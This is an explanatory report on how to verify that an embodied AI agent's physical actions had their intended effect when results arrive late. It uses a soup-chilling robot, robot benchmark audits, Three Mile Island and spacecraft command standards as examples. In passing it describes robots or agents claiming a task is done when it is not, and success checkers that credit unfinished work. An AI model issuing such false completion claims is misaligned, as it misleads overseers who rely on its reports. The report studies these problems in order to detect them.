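# Checking whether a robot's actions worked when the results come late

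## Commands, device states and effects in the world

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that acts on the physical world through a robot, a vehicle or a set of connected devices. It often has to start its next job before anyone can see whether the last one worked. Somebody has to find out later, often from poor evidence, whether the action had its intended effect, whether it did harm elsewhere, and when to call the job done. Psychologists studied the same difficulty in people who control slow processes, such as industrial plants and forest fires, long before language models ran robots, and much of their vocabulary applies to robots too.

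A robot in a restaurant kitchen might have to chill a pot of soup from 60 °C to below 5 °C. It puts the pot in a chiller, closes the door, presses start and gets its next job, washing a crate of carrots. The soup takes about two hours to cool. Until then, a report that the soup is cold would be false, even if the robot has done everything right so far.

When the agent presses start, it gives a command. The device state is the machine's condition afterwards, with the door shut and the compressor running. The effect is the resulting change in the world, here cold soup two hours later, which is also the intended effect because the purpose was to cool the soup. A command may not produce the right device state, for example if the button doesn't register the press. The machine can also be in the right state without producing the intended effect. The compressor can run all afternoon with a worn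 door seal, or with a pot so deep that the middle of the soup stays lukewarm.

A record that a command was issued is easy to get, but it doesn't show that the device moved or that the action had its intended effect. Google's developer guide *Task orchestration* has a teaching example in which a model must put a blue block in an orange bowl by calling two functions, one to move the arm and one to work the gripper. There is no actual arm, and each function only prints a line of text describing the movement. That is reasonable for a lesson in calling functions, but the same line would be printed if a real robot dropped the block. In the simulator used in *From Language to Action* (2026), a study of language models as robot controllers, an object counts as grasped once the arm has moved close to it, so a successful grasp shows only where the arm is. The study acknowledges this limitation.

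*RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated testbed for general-purpose models that operate robots. The robot's software returns the steps it completed and any errors, so the model can distinguish a rejected command from one that ran without its intended effect. A separate checker determines success by inspecting the simulated objects and events, sometimes with information that the model never receives. A completed call or the model's statement that it has finished does not count as success. Real settings, such as kitchens, have no such checker unless someone installs one.

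### The agent, the overseer and the word "done"

The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reserves a similar term for systems that use feedback from each physical action to revise later decisions. The wider definition also includes poor but easily built designs, such as a language model that switches on a heater and never checks whether the room warms up.

The overseer is the person or team responsible for what the agent does, in the soup case probably the head cook. How much an overseer sees depends on how much the robot does alone. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, ranks autonomy from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, a person keeps the robot in sight, ready to take over. At level 4, nobody has to step in on site, and people handle exceptions through tickets. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended level 4 operation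 across a broad domain, but the field is moving towards it. A cook might notice that the chiller door is ajar at level 2, but at level 4 would learn of it only if a ticket reported it.

A completion claim is the acting agent's own statement that the task is done, such as the message "soup chilled" from a robot's software. A success detector is a program or model that judges from recordings or sensor data whether a task succeeded. It may be a separate system or share the agent's cameras and even its neural network. Chen and colleagues warn that even separate models can miss the same failures if they work from the same observations or similar training data.

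A side effect is a change that an action causes beyond its intended effect, such as the hot pot warming a tray of cream desserts on the shelf above. Programmers use the term differently. In *ETA* (2026), a software framework for robot agents, every tool has a "side-effect class", and the class for tools that change the world covers both wanted and unwanted changes. The class also determines whether the agent must take a fresh observation after calling the tool. This rule is sensible, but an observation taken right after the robot presses start shows that the chiller door is shut, not whether the soup has cooled.

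### How a model controls a machine

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes recent camera images, an instruction in words and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some or all of that sequence, the sensors take new readings, and the network computes the next sequence. The network's feedback is what the cameras and joint sensors measure at that moment, sometimes along with force or touch readings.

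Many of these models act on the current observation alone, which may be enough for catching a slipping cup. But *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) points out that two situations that look identical may call for different actions. A closed chiller, for example, looks the same after five minutes as after two hours. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), a memory system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines video of the last few seconds with a running text summary, which lets a robot keep track of a task for up to fifteen minutes. That is long enough to clean a kitchen, but only an eighth of the two-hour chilling time. A written note could last longer, but it would only record when the pot went in, so someone would still have to measure the soup's temperature to know whether it had cooled.

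A language model can also control a robot by calling tools. It writes the name of a function and its settings, ordinary software runs the function on the machine, and the result comes back as text or images for the next call. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), for example, a model controls a simulated arm with nine such tools, which measure the scene, answer a question about the camera image, report the robot's state, move the gripper, open and close it, and send the arm home. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the model gets current images, the robot's state, and a short history of its earlier decisions and their observed effects.

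The two kinds of control often work together. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) present a Google model that plans the steps of a task, hands the movements to a vision-language-action model and tracks progress on continuous video. They say that knowing when a task is done is one of the hardest challenges in robotics. Their examples are tightening a light bulb and tying a trash bag, both of which finish in view of the camera.

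The usual feedback doesn't show whether soup behind a door is ready. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, tabulates the feedback that such systems return during execution, and the recurring entries are vision, state and execution status. The system can use the temperature inside a pot only if someone supplies a tool that reads it. The rule for stopping may not check the effect either. The example program in the Indonesian edition of Google's developer guide, *Orkestrasi tugas*, runs each call that the model requests and repeats until the model stops calling functions or hits a step limit, and neither condition requires a check on the block or the bowl.

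In *HoloAgent-0*, a framework for real robots, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) require each call to include its expected effect as well as its command. The robot's software publishes a running trace of progress, type of failure, confidence and chances of recovery, and the system compares this trace with the expected effect. Their reason is that physical skills, unlike software tools, can fail partially and return delayed or incomplete feedback. For the soup, the call would at least record "below 5 °C" as the expected effect, but the temperature reading would not arrive any sooner.

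### Dead time, time constant and reporting delay

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer spent years studying what he called dynamic decision making, in which a person makes a series of connected decisions, in real time, about a situation that changes both by itself and because of those decisions. Brehmer (1989), in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*, notes that in some industrial processes the effects of a control action may not appear for hours. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three reasons for such delays.

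Dead time is the interval after an action before its effect begins to show. For example, just after a chiller starts, a probe in the middle of a pot of soup still reads 60 °C because the cooling has not reached it.

The time constant has to do with how slowly the process moves once it has begun. Brehmer and Elg use the term loosely, for the time a decision needs to take effect. Engineers give it a number. If the soup loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air around it, its temperature after t minutes is roughly

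T(t) = A + (T₀ − A) · e^(−(t − d)/τ), for t later than d,

where A is the air temperature, T₀ the starting temperature, d the dead time and τ the time constant. In each stretch of τ minutes the soup covers about 63 percent of the distance that remains. Suppose the air is at 0 °C, the dead time is 10 minutes and the time constant 45. The soup is then at 22 °C after 55 minutes and at 8 °C after 100, and it passes 5 °C at about minute 122. Real soup is messier, but the shape is right: most of the cooling comes early, and the last few degrees take a disproportionate share of the wait.

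The reporting delay, which Brehmer and Elg call an information delay, is the time it takes for information about a change in the world to reach whoever must judge it. If the chiller sends its probe reading to a screen every 20 minutes and the soup cools past 5 °C at minute 122, the screen doesn't show this until minute 140.

All three delays look the same to the person waiting, who has had no news since the start. Suppose the cook looks at the screen at minute 15 and sees 60 °C. The cooling may not have begun, it may have begun too gently to show, the screen may be behind, or the chiller may be broken. (With the numbers above, the screen is behind and the soup is at about 54 °C.) Brehmer and Elg conclude that telling the delays apart takes additional information about the task, such as how often the screen updates or how long this pot usually takes. The right response depends on which delay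 it is. For example, a handheld thermometer gets around a reporting delay completely but does not shorten dead time.

Brehmer and Nählinder write in *Achieving what cannot be done* that people can watch the effects of a time constant develop, as when a fire chief sees crews travelling towards a fire, but have to infer what is happening during dead time or when reports are late. In a closed chiller, even the effects of a time constant are hidden from view.

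### Late, hidden and ambiguous feedback

Waiting is a reasonable response to late feedback, but it doesn't help when feedback is hidden, meaning that no sensor will ever show the effect. For example, kitchens cool soup quickly because bacteria multiply in warm food. No instrument in the room will show whether they multiplied in a particular pot, and by next morning soup that took two hours to cool and soup that took eight can look alike and both measure 3 °C. The overseer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a temperature record of the cooling, which someone must have arranged before the pot went in. Cameras have the same limit. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that even the best viewpoint cannot reveal a covered interior or the inner properties of a material, so a robot has to probe or open things to examine them.

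Hidden feedback is easy to mistake for late feedback because, in both cases, no feedback arrives at first. The mistake is harmful if people take the continued lack of feedback as a sign that the action worked.

Feedback is ambiguous when several causes could explain it. If the probe reads 20 °C after two hours, the soup is not cold, but the reading doesn't show why. The door seal may leak, the pot may be too full, a cook may have held the door open, or the robot's press on the start button may have registered only at the second attempt, an hour late. Chen and colleagues make the same point about a robot that misses the target area when placing an object. The failure is clear, but the robot may have identified the wrong spot, followed an unsuitable plan or moved badly. Retrying helps if the robot moved badly, but repeats the error if the spot or plan was wrong.

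*Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) warns that without an explicit status message from each robot skill, a language model may suggest a plausible but wrong cause. A wrong explanation for the warm soup, for example, might send a technician to check a working compressor. A second reading that would differ depending on the cause, such as a log of when the door was open, helps more than studying the first reading for longer.

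### Why delay weighs more on physical agents

Software agents also wait for results. A bank may take days to confirm whether it has accepted a program's payment. Waiting is harder for physical agents, mainly because the world keeps changing in the meantime. RobotWorld pauses its simulated physics while the model reasons, which suits a test of reasoning but does not happen in a real kitchen. Brehmer and Elg describe the consequence for a fire chief. The fire spreads while the crews travel, so the chief must send as many crews as the fire will need when they arrive, which may be more than it seems to need now. If the chiller has failed, the kitchen robot's soup stays warm enough for bacteria to grow while the robot waits.

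Many physical actions are also hard to undo. Chilling the soup properly at six o'clock, for example, does not reverse the four hours it spent at 30 °C. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that software systems routinely offer easy resets and can restore an earlier state, whereas embodied systems generally have no established way to reset easily and can restore an earlier state only partially at best. Physical trials use up time, hardware and sometimes the objects themselves, and a failure can damage the scene or the robot. Chen and colleagues rightly note that the distinction is not absolute, because some digital transactions are irreversible too. But a failed physical action can change the position of things, the condition of materials and the supplies that remain, without leaving a complete record of those changes to work back from.

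In the meantime, the robot also does other jobs that depend on the soup being cold. After the carrots, it labels the chiller with today's date, scrubs the only other large pot, and puts the soup on tomorrow's lunch list. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* counts a plan as sound only if each skill ends in a state that meets the needs of the next, and here nobody has checked that state. If the soup turns out warm, the kitchen staff will have to correct the label and the menu as well as throw away the soup.

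Chen and colleagues therefore count a verdict as correct only if it arrives while a retry, a new plan or a halt can still change the outcome. A probe reading after two hours comes in time to change tomorrow's lunch, but too late for the cream desserts on the shelf above, which began to warm in the first few minutes.

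## Stating the intended effect before acting

An outcome statement is a written condition that must hold for an action to count as successful, with a deadline and the evidence that will show whether it was met. Someone should write it before the robot presses start, because it is easy to relax the standard once the result is known. For example, if the probe reads 6 °C two hours later and the soup is already on tomorrow's menu, staff may decide that 6 °C is cold enough.

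For the soup, the head cook might write:

> Within 120 minutes of the start, the core of the soup falls below 5 °C and then stays there for 30 minutes. The evidence is the reading from a probe in the middle of the pot. The desserts on the shelf above stay below 8 °C throughout.

The condition specifies the core temperature because the soup at the edge of the pot cools first. Specifying the probe in advance means that its reading counts if the chiller's own display disagrees.

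Without a deadline, the statement could never be proved false, because soup that is still warm at midnight may be cold by morning. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety test for simulated robot arms, includes rules such as the one that a released object must eventually settle. Without a time limit, a monitor could find such a rule broken only at the last frame of a run, so the test gives every "eventually" a limit of five seconds.

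*RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 simulated tasks in which a correct movement fails if it comes at the wrong time, such as taking film out of a developer bath too late. Models that predict the coming scene along with their own movements succeeded in 14.8% of runs without time limits, 10.0% with them, and 3.8% when the clock also ran while the model computed. Only 8 of the 42 time-limited tasks take their easiest limit from a documented time, and the researchers based the others on what a reference controller could manage. That is fair in a test of speed, but the cook's deadline should depend on how fast bacteria multiply in the food, even if the kitchen's chiller is too weak to meet it.

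The time a condition must last can be written as a hold or a fixed window, and Yang and colleagues use both in their simulated testbed. A violation restarts the timer in a hold, while in a fixed window it counts against the robot even if the condition is met again afterwards. The soup's 30 minutes are a hold, so a brief rise above 5 °C causes a delay but need not spoil the result. The desserts need a fixed window, since cream that has melted and set again is still ruined.

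The statement needs the dessert clause because without it the robot could damage the desserts and still count as succeeding with the soup. Some robot tests have similar clauses. In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a robot that handles jelly must lift it, return it and release it without damaging it at any point. *ManipScope* (2026) rejects a button press if the robot also shifts a nearby object by 5 cm or more. Such clauses cover only the side effects they list, so checking for others remains a separate task.

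### The soup in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on measurements that change over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build it from threshold predicates, which compare a measurement with a limit, and operators that place them in time. The soup's requirement becomes

F[0,120] G[0,30] (T < 5)

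where T is the core temperature in °C and the numbers in square brackets are minutes. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. T < 5 is true or false at each moment. G means "at all times within", so G[0,30] (T < 5) is true at a given moment if the soup stays below 5 °C from then until 30 minutes later. F means "at some time within", so F[0,120] requires such a moment to come no later than 120 minutes after the start. With D for the desserts' temperature and ∧ for "and", the cook can add ∧ G[0,150] (D < 8).

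Whoever writes the formula must settle a question that the English sentence leaves open. "Within 120 minutes" might cover only the fall in temperature, or also the 30 minutes of staying cold, which would make the formula F[0,90] G[0,30] (T < 5). Soup that reaches 5 °C at minute 100 can pass the first version but not the second. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which leaves unclear whether a robot heading for B must avoid A. Their software keeps each grammatical reading as a separate formula with a plausibility score, so that a person can pick one before the robot moves.

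The logic also measures the margin by which a requirement passes or fails, called its robustness. For the predicate T < 5, the robustness is 5 − T. G takes the lowest value in its interval, and F takes the highest. The soup in the earlier cooling example is at 5.2 °C at minute 120, so its robustness is about −0.2. It has failed, but the small margin suggests that the chiller is slightly slow rather than broken. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), whose tool *SPECOLA* checks such formulas while a simulated robot works, argue that plain success rates hide these margins, including when a success was close to failure.

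The formula also sets the latest time at which a verdict must be possible. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a program library for monitoring such formulas, adds up the nested time limits, here 120 + 30 = 150 minutes, and postpones the evaluation until then. A cook can sometimes tell sooner. Soup at 12 °C at minute 120 has already failed, and soup that has been below 5 °C since minute 95 meets the condition at minute 125.

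### Planning around a delayed effect

A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal, using a model of what each action needs and changes. To fit the carrots in while the soup cools, it must represent the delay. In *PDDL2.1* (2011), a paper that first appeared in 2003, Maria Fox and Derek Long extended the standard planning language PDDL with durative actions, which take time. The chilling could look like this:

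```
(:durative-action chill
 :parameters (?p - pot ?c - chiller)
 :duration (= ?duration 120)
 :condition (and (at start (in ?p ?c))
                 (over all (shut ?c))
                 (at end (running ?c)))
 :effect (and (at start (running ?c))
              (at end (cold ?p))))
```

The pot must be in the chiller at the start, the door must stay shut throughout, and the chiller must still be running at the end. In the model, the chiller runs from the start and the soup becomes cold at minute 120. Meanwhile, the planner can schedule anything that doesn't open the door.

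The language cannot express conditions or effects at other times within an action. Smith (2011), in *The Case for Durative Actions*, criticized this using the example of a spacecraft that turns by firing its thrusters briefly, coasting for several minutes and firing them again. A simple durative action occupies the thruster controller for the whole turn. Splitting the turn into smaller actions is possible but clumsy. In the soup example, the cook would need a second action for the 30 minutes of staying cold, and if the desserts warmed at minute 5, that effect would have to be placed at the start or end of the action.

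A bigger problem for anyone who wants to check the outcome is that the effects in the model are only predictions. In Fox and Long's example of heating a pan of water, the action has a fixed duration and an effect that assigns the water a new temperature. The person who writes the model has to make sure that nothing else changes the temperature in the meantime. The "cold" in the chilling action is also a prediction, and a planner that relies on it has not measured the soup's temperature.

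PDDL2.1 also requires a person to supply the durations. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns delays from experience. It separates the robot's own actions, such as switching on a burner, from background processes that continue on their own, such as water heating. Each process has conditions for starting, conditions that must hold until it finishes, an effect, and a probability distribution for the delay. In one simulation, the system learned that a full jug on a lit burner becomes hot after about 18 time steps if the jug stays in place and the burner stays on, even if the robot leaves.

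The system starts learning from one or two demonstrations and continues as the robot tries out plans. It cuts its recordings wherever a fact about the scene changes, discards the changes that the robot's own actions explain, and groups the rest by what changed. A language model suggests conditions that might cause each change, and a statistical score favours simple conditions that fit the recordings. The planner can then include waiting as an action, and the wait ends as soon as any fact in the scene changes. For example, it can plan to fill the jug, put it on the burner, switch the burner on, wait, and switch the burner off.

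Liang and colleagues tested the system on 50 new tasks in each of five simulated settings, and repeated the whole experiment five times. The new tasks had more objects and harder goals than the training tasks. The system solved 99.3% of the coffee-making tasks, 93.3% of the plant-watering tasks, 92.7% of the water-boiling tasks, 98.7% of the domino tasks and 97.3% of the tasks in which fans blow a ball through a maze. The researchers report that a version with hand-written rules but the same delay for every process solved almost none of the tasks, so the system needed to know how long each process takes.

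The system's failures at boiling water were partly due to an incomplete model. It learned that water spills when the tap runs with no jug beneath it, but not that water also spills when the jug is full. The researchers also gave it all the object features it needed, so it never had to work out from camera images whether the water was hot. With the soup in a closed chiller and no probe, only a time limit or an unrelated event would end the robot's wait.

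### Errors in written success conditions

Even when the intended effect is stated clearly, someone must write code to check whether the condition holds. In simulated tests, this code is usually a hand-written success checker. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three robot benchmarks and found 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects made checkers accept unfinished work, which the paper calls phantom success and this report calls false success. The other 21 made checkers reject valid work.

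Developers often test a checker on a scripted expert that does the task exactly as intended. A trained robot model may stop halfway or finish the task another way, producing scenes on which nobody tested the checker. The audit program, SimAudit, searches for such scenes. A language model describes what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checker's code accepts. It proposes up to four scenes per task in which the two might differ, builds them in the simulator and runs the original checker on them. A reviewing model then judges the pictures without seeing the code.

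The program proposed 568 scenes, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183. The visual review rejected about two-thirds of those, for example because the scene would require an object to move in a physically impossible way. Two people confirmed that all 61 remaining cases were real defects, and they found none in a random sample of 50 rejected cases. The program made at most four guesses per task, so it may well have missed other defects. Each task took 18 minutes and cost $0.78, so it is practical to run the program before publishing a benchmark.

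Song and colleagues sort the defects into five causes:

| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | The robot has to shake a bottle, but passes by lifting it 3 cm |
| Proxy signal | 16 | An object counts as released while the gripper still holds it |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The robot has to pick up two bottles, but fails unless they end up at the centre of the table |
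| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup |
| Transient success | 3 | Three stacked blocks pass although the stack is about to topple |

Checks with unstated requirements always rejected valid work. Checks that omitted conditions, used loose geometric criteria or accepted transient success always credited unfinished work. Checks that relied on proxy signals made both errors.

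In the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the proxy signal was nearly always the gripper command, which is the last value the software sent to the gripper. The checkers count a value above 0.8 as open and a value below 0.2 as closed. In one case, the robot was holding a computer mouse 21 cm above its stand when the software sent the "open" command. The checker registered success at the next simulation step, before the fingers had moved. In another case, a cup stood properly on its coaster and the arm had left, but the checker kept returning failure because the command was 0.7. Both errors come from treating the command as if it showed the gripper's actual state, or even the effect of the action.

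Some of these false successes would have become real if the runs had continued. In ten RoboTwin cases, the benchmark recorded success while the gripper still held the object. When the researchers let those runs continue and the gripper opened, every object ended up in the right place. But the benchmark would also have recorded success for a robot that stopped without letting go.

The repairs follow the order in which a checker works. First, it should measure the physical state, so the repaired checkers check for force between the fingers and the object. Then its conditions should match the instruction, so the repairs add missing conditions and delete any that the instruction doesn't require. Finally, success must hold for one second. The repaired checkers still passed 1,233 runs by the scripted experts, so the repairs had not made the tasks harder than intended.

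The researchers then used both sets of checkers to score the same runs by published robot models. The largest change was for the model VPP on RoboDojo, where 9.1% of verdicts changed and its success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. That test covered only 11 tasks, all with known defects, so the figure overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 3.1% to 5.6% of verdicts changed. The models' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

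Scores on single tasks changed far more than the averages. On RoboTwin's bell-pressing task, the model X-VLA's score fell from 95% to 20%. The gripper often stopped just above the bell, and the original score counted this as a success because the simulator registered contact across the gap.

### Requests that nobody can fully specify

The benchmark tasks come with short instructions about a few objects, but a household request might be "tidy the kitchen before my parents arrive". Nobody can list in advance everything that would count as tidy, and trying to do so might take longer than the task itself. The audit partly supports this objection, since missing conditions were the most common defect even in tasks as simple as shaking a bottle.

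Even a partial statement of the intended effect rules out some false successes. The householder could ask for an empty sink, knives in their block and nothing thrown away except food scraps, all by six o'clock. If there are plates in the sink at six, the job isn't done, even if the robot reports that it is. But the kitchen could meet all these conditions and still have flour on the floor, so meeting them doesn't prove that the job is done. A partial statement also leaves the robot free to choose its method. *LLM4Robot-Bench* does this by fixing the starting conditions, goal and constraints without prescribing a series of actions.

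Some conditions apply to every request, so they need to be written only once. Under one rule in *SafeManip*, a robot that has touched raw food must be sanitised before it picks up ready-to-eat food. Such rules can catch a robot that puts away a salad with chicken juice on its gripper, though they don't define what a tidy kitchen is.

The list should include only conditions that the householder would insist on after seeing the result, because extra conditions can cause acceptable results to be rejected. One RoboDojo checker rejects a figure 8 that the robot has turned by 180 degrees, although it looks the same. A householder who specifies the angle of every cup will get similar rejections. Fushimi and colleagues' method can help with grammatical ambiguity, but grammar doesn't settle what "tidy" means, so the robot may have to ask.

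### What one second of persistence is worth

One second is a sensible test for objects that might fall. The overhanging stack of blocks in the audit was falling within 60 milliseconds of passing. Transient success accounted for only 3 of the 61 defects, but in the five models' runs on RoboTwin it accounted for 50 of the 175 successes that no longer counted under the repaired checkers. A one-second rule is still stricter than some current practice. *ManipScope* records success as soon as its condition is met, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robot tasks, requires some conditions to hold for only 0.17 seconds.

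For the soup, a one-second hold is almost useless as a check. Suppose the chiller fails just as the core reaches 5 °C, and the soup warms towards the kitchen's 20 °C with the same 45-minute time constant as before. After one second it is less than a hundredth of a degree warmer, which no kitchen probe would show. After 30 minutes it is about 7 °C warmer. If the probe reports every 20 minutes, most one-second periods contain no reading, and even a 30-minute hold includes only one or two.

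How long an effect should have to last before the action counts as successful depends on how the effect could be undone and how quickly that would show. A stack of blocks topples in a moment, while a refrigerator door left ajar might take half an hour to warm the soup noticeably. Even a thirty-minute check gives little evidence about the rest of the night. Requiring the soup to stay cold until lunch the next day would be a more convincing test, but the result would come too late for anyone to cook another soup.

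## Choosing a signal that shows the effect

The cook's outcome statement relies on a probe in the middle of the pot. Many kitchens would use something easier, such as the light on the chiller's panel. That light is a proxy signal, a reading that stands in for the effect without measuring it. Proxies are popular because they are fast and inexpensive, and they are often good enough. But in one well-documented nuclear accident, a proxy misled trained operators for more than two hours.

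### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water that circulated under high pressure. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve at its top opened if the pressure got too high, and whatever escaped ran through a pipe to a drain tank. If the relief valve failed to close, operators could shut the block valve, a backup in the same line.

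At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) gives the timing. Within six seconds the reactor pressure reached 2,255 psi and the relief valve opened, as designed. The reactor shut down, and by about 15 seconds the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi, where the valve should have closed. It stuck open, and water and steam escaped until an operator shut the block valve 2.3 hours after the pumps stopped.

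The control panel had one red light for the relief valve. According to NRC's *Human Factors* (1979), a staff draft for the agency's inquiry, the light was on while an electrical signal held the valve open and went out when that signal ended. It went out on time, and the operators thought the valve was closed. The light showed the command, but its label suggested that it showed the valve's state. The original control room had no light for this valve. The plant installed one in response to an earlier failure in March 1978, when the valve had failed open.

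Two other readings pointed to an open valve. The emergency procedure, which the operators had memorised, listed the signs as a discharge pipe hotter than 200 °F (93 °C) and rising temperature and pressure in the drain tank. The pipe reached 285 °F (141 °C). But a valve that drained into the same tank, probably a safety valve next to the relief valve, had been leaking since the previous autumn, so the pipe normally read about 180 °F and somebody had to pump out the tank about once a shift. The crew therefore blamed the heat on the old leak and the relief valve's brief opening. They also seem to have believed that a stuck-open valve would heat the pipe to more than 500 °F, though it could reach only about 300 °F.

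The drain tank's gauges were behind the control panel, about 50 feet from where the operators normally worked, and showed only current values. An operator who checked them 10 to 15 minutes into the accident found the tank full. A supervisor who checked a little later found it empty, and the crew correctly concluded that the tank's safety disc had burst. They still blamed the old leak and the brief opening, because the gauges kept no record of how the tank had filled.

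According to the NRC staff, a supervisor arriving for the next shift finally compared the temperatures of two pipes. The relief valve's pipe was at 229 °F, about 25 °F hotter than the safety valve's, which suggested that the problem was the relief valve rather than the leaking safety valve. The staff thought it reasonable to assume that a light driven by the relief valve's actual position would have led the operators to close the block valve before the core was damaged.

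A second proxy, the water level in the pressurizer, did at least as much harm. The operators had learned to read it as a measure of all the water in the system. Emergency pumps began adding water two minutes into the accident, but the operators cut the flow because the level was high. Steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the system was losing water. The falling pressure was evidence of a leak, but no instrument measured the water in the reactor itself. For most of the first hour and a half, the net flow was about 25 gallons a minute instead of 1,000. The staff concluded that the full flow would have kept the core covered.

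In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), a study for the NRC, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues blamed the control room's equipment, procedures and training more than the operators. They also found that written instructions for control actions seldom included the response an operator should expect. Stating how long the pipe should take to cool after the valve closed would have helped, because leftover heat could reasonably explain a hot pipe after five minutes but not after an hour.

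### Davis-Besse and the rule on valve position

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. An NRC record shows the pressure falling from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes. The pressurizer level also reached its maximum there. But about 25 minutes later, according to another NRC record, an operator realised that the valve was open and closed the block valve.

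Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that night, doesn't think his crew read their instruments better than the crew at Three Mile Island. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls that his crew also turned off the emergency water because the level was rising, and that all five licensed operators involved went along with it. The manufacturer's training assumed that pressure and level would fall together in a leak, which is wrong for a leak at the top of the pressurizer. Derivan is openly defending fellow operators, but the NRC staff's account of the training agrees with his. Kadak notes in *Operational Reactor Safety* that the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of full power, while Three Mile Island was at 97%. A reactor at low power has less leftover heat to remove, so the Davis-Besse crew had more time to recover from the same mistake.

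Davis-Besse therefore shows that finding the fault sooner limits the damage, but it doesn't show how much a better signal would have helped. A case at Beznau, a Swiss plant, addresses that question more directly. A reader of Devanney's newsletter, citing the NRC's inquiry, commented that a mechanical position indicator in the control room let the crew find their open relief valve in about three minutes. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the NRC staff's reasoning.

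According to NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, item II.D.3 of the action plan drawn up after the accident required every licensed plant and every applicant to show the position of these valves in the control room. The April 1979 bulletin had already told plant owners to instruct operators to check the pressure and other readings rather than rely on the pressurizer level alone. Today the agency's staff review control rooms against NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which also cover the quality of displayed data and how often it updates. These guidelines are criteria for reviewers rather than legal requirements.

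Ordinary industrial software can still show a command where an operator expects a measurement. Documentation from AVEVA, which makes control-room displays, recommends that the symbol for a control valve show the measured position, or the commanded position if there is no reading. An operator who doesn't know which valves have sensors could see a command to close and think the valve has closed. AVEVA's *Valve Status by Color symbol component* describes a better design, in which symbols use colour to show both the requested and the actual status. If a valve has no sensor, its symbol should show that the position is unknown.

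### A ladder of confirmation

Spacecraft operators can't walk over to a valve and look at it, so they have had to define carefully what counts as confirmation. Evidence that an action worked can be arranged as a ladder:

1. The machine received the command.
2. It started to carry it out.
3. The device reached the intended state.
4. A measurement near the device shows a local effect.
5. A measurement shows the final effect, the one in the outcome statement.

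The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, a joint effort of space agencies and industry, has a standard for the messages that pass between spacecraft and ground. Each command carries four bits, which rlhoussaine, in *PUS Service*, lists as requests for reports of acceptance, start, progress and completion. In the standard itself, ECSS (2016) requires the spacecraft to report a failed completion in every case, but a successful one only if the sender requested it. Ground staff who receive no success report therefore need to know whether anyone asked for one. (ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2024) is a draft revision.)

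The last of the four reports, "completion", can mean only that a command has reached its device, or it can mean that a procedure has checked its result. To switch a device on, for example, the spacecraft's device service checks that it knows the address and sends the command there. For other low-level commands, it transmits the data, checks the transmission and reports a failure if that check fails. None of these steps checks whether a heater draws current, let alone whether the fuel line beside it gets warm. The omission is deliberate, because engineers mainly use this service to bypass the normal onboard software, for instance when troubleshooting.

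A separate standard on operating spacecraft, ECSS (2025), covers more of the gap. It requires that ground staff be able to observe the effect of every command in the spacecraft's data. Status readings must come from direct measurement rather than secondary effects, especially for switches, and staff must be able to determine the spacecraft's condition without knowing which commands it received. The light at Three Mile Island would not have met this standard. But the standard's examples concern the state of onboard equipment, so a spacecraft could meet it and still give no evidence above the third rung.

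The standard also requires a positive acknowledgement when the effect of a command was already in place before the command ran. This is sensible because the desired state exists, but it means that a true success report doesn't prove the command changed anything. Neither does a measurement showing the desired state. Armitage and Kalicharan, engineers at the space company Terma, compare the two kinds of evidence in *Advanced Telecommand Verification*. A completion report refers to a particular command, but the spacecraft must be designed to send it. Checking that a measured value changes as expected works on almost any spacecraft, but the value may have changed for another reason. They think it reasonable to use both when a command completes. A widely used ESA control system allowed only one kind of check at each stage, so several missions put the second in a slot meant for progress reports.

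They also describe a check that treats any change in a reading as an error unless someone has sent a command that would cause it. In the kitchen, this check would raise an alarm if the chiller door opened when nobody had told the robot to open it.

The possible signals for the soup can be ranked the same way. Suppose the start light comes on when the panel registers the press, and the kitchen has fitted a meter to the compressor's power cable.

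| Rung | Signal | Speed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command received | Start light | At once | The compressor may not run |
| Execution started | Compressor current | Seconds | A running compressor may not cool |
| Device reached its state | Door switch, with the current | Seconds | A worn seal can leak behind a shut door |
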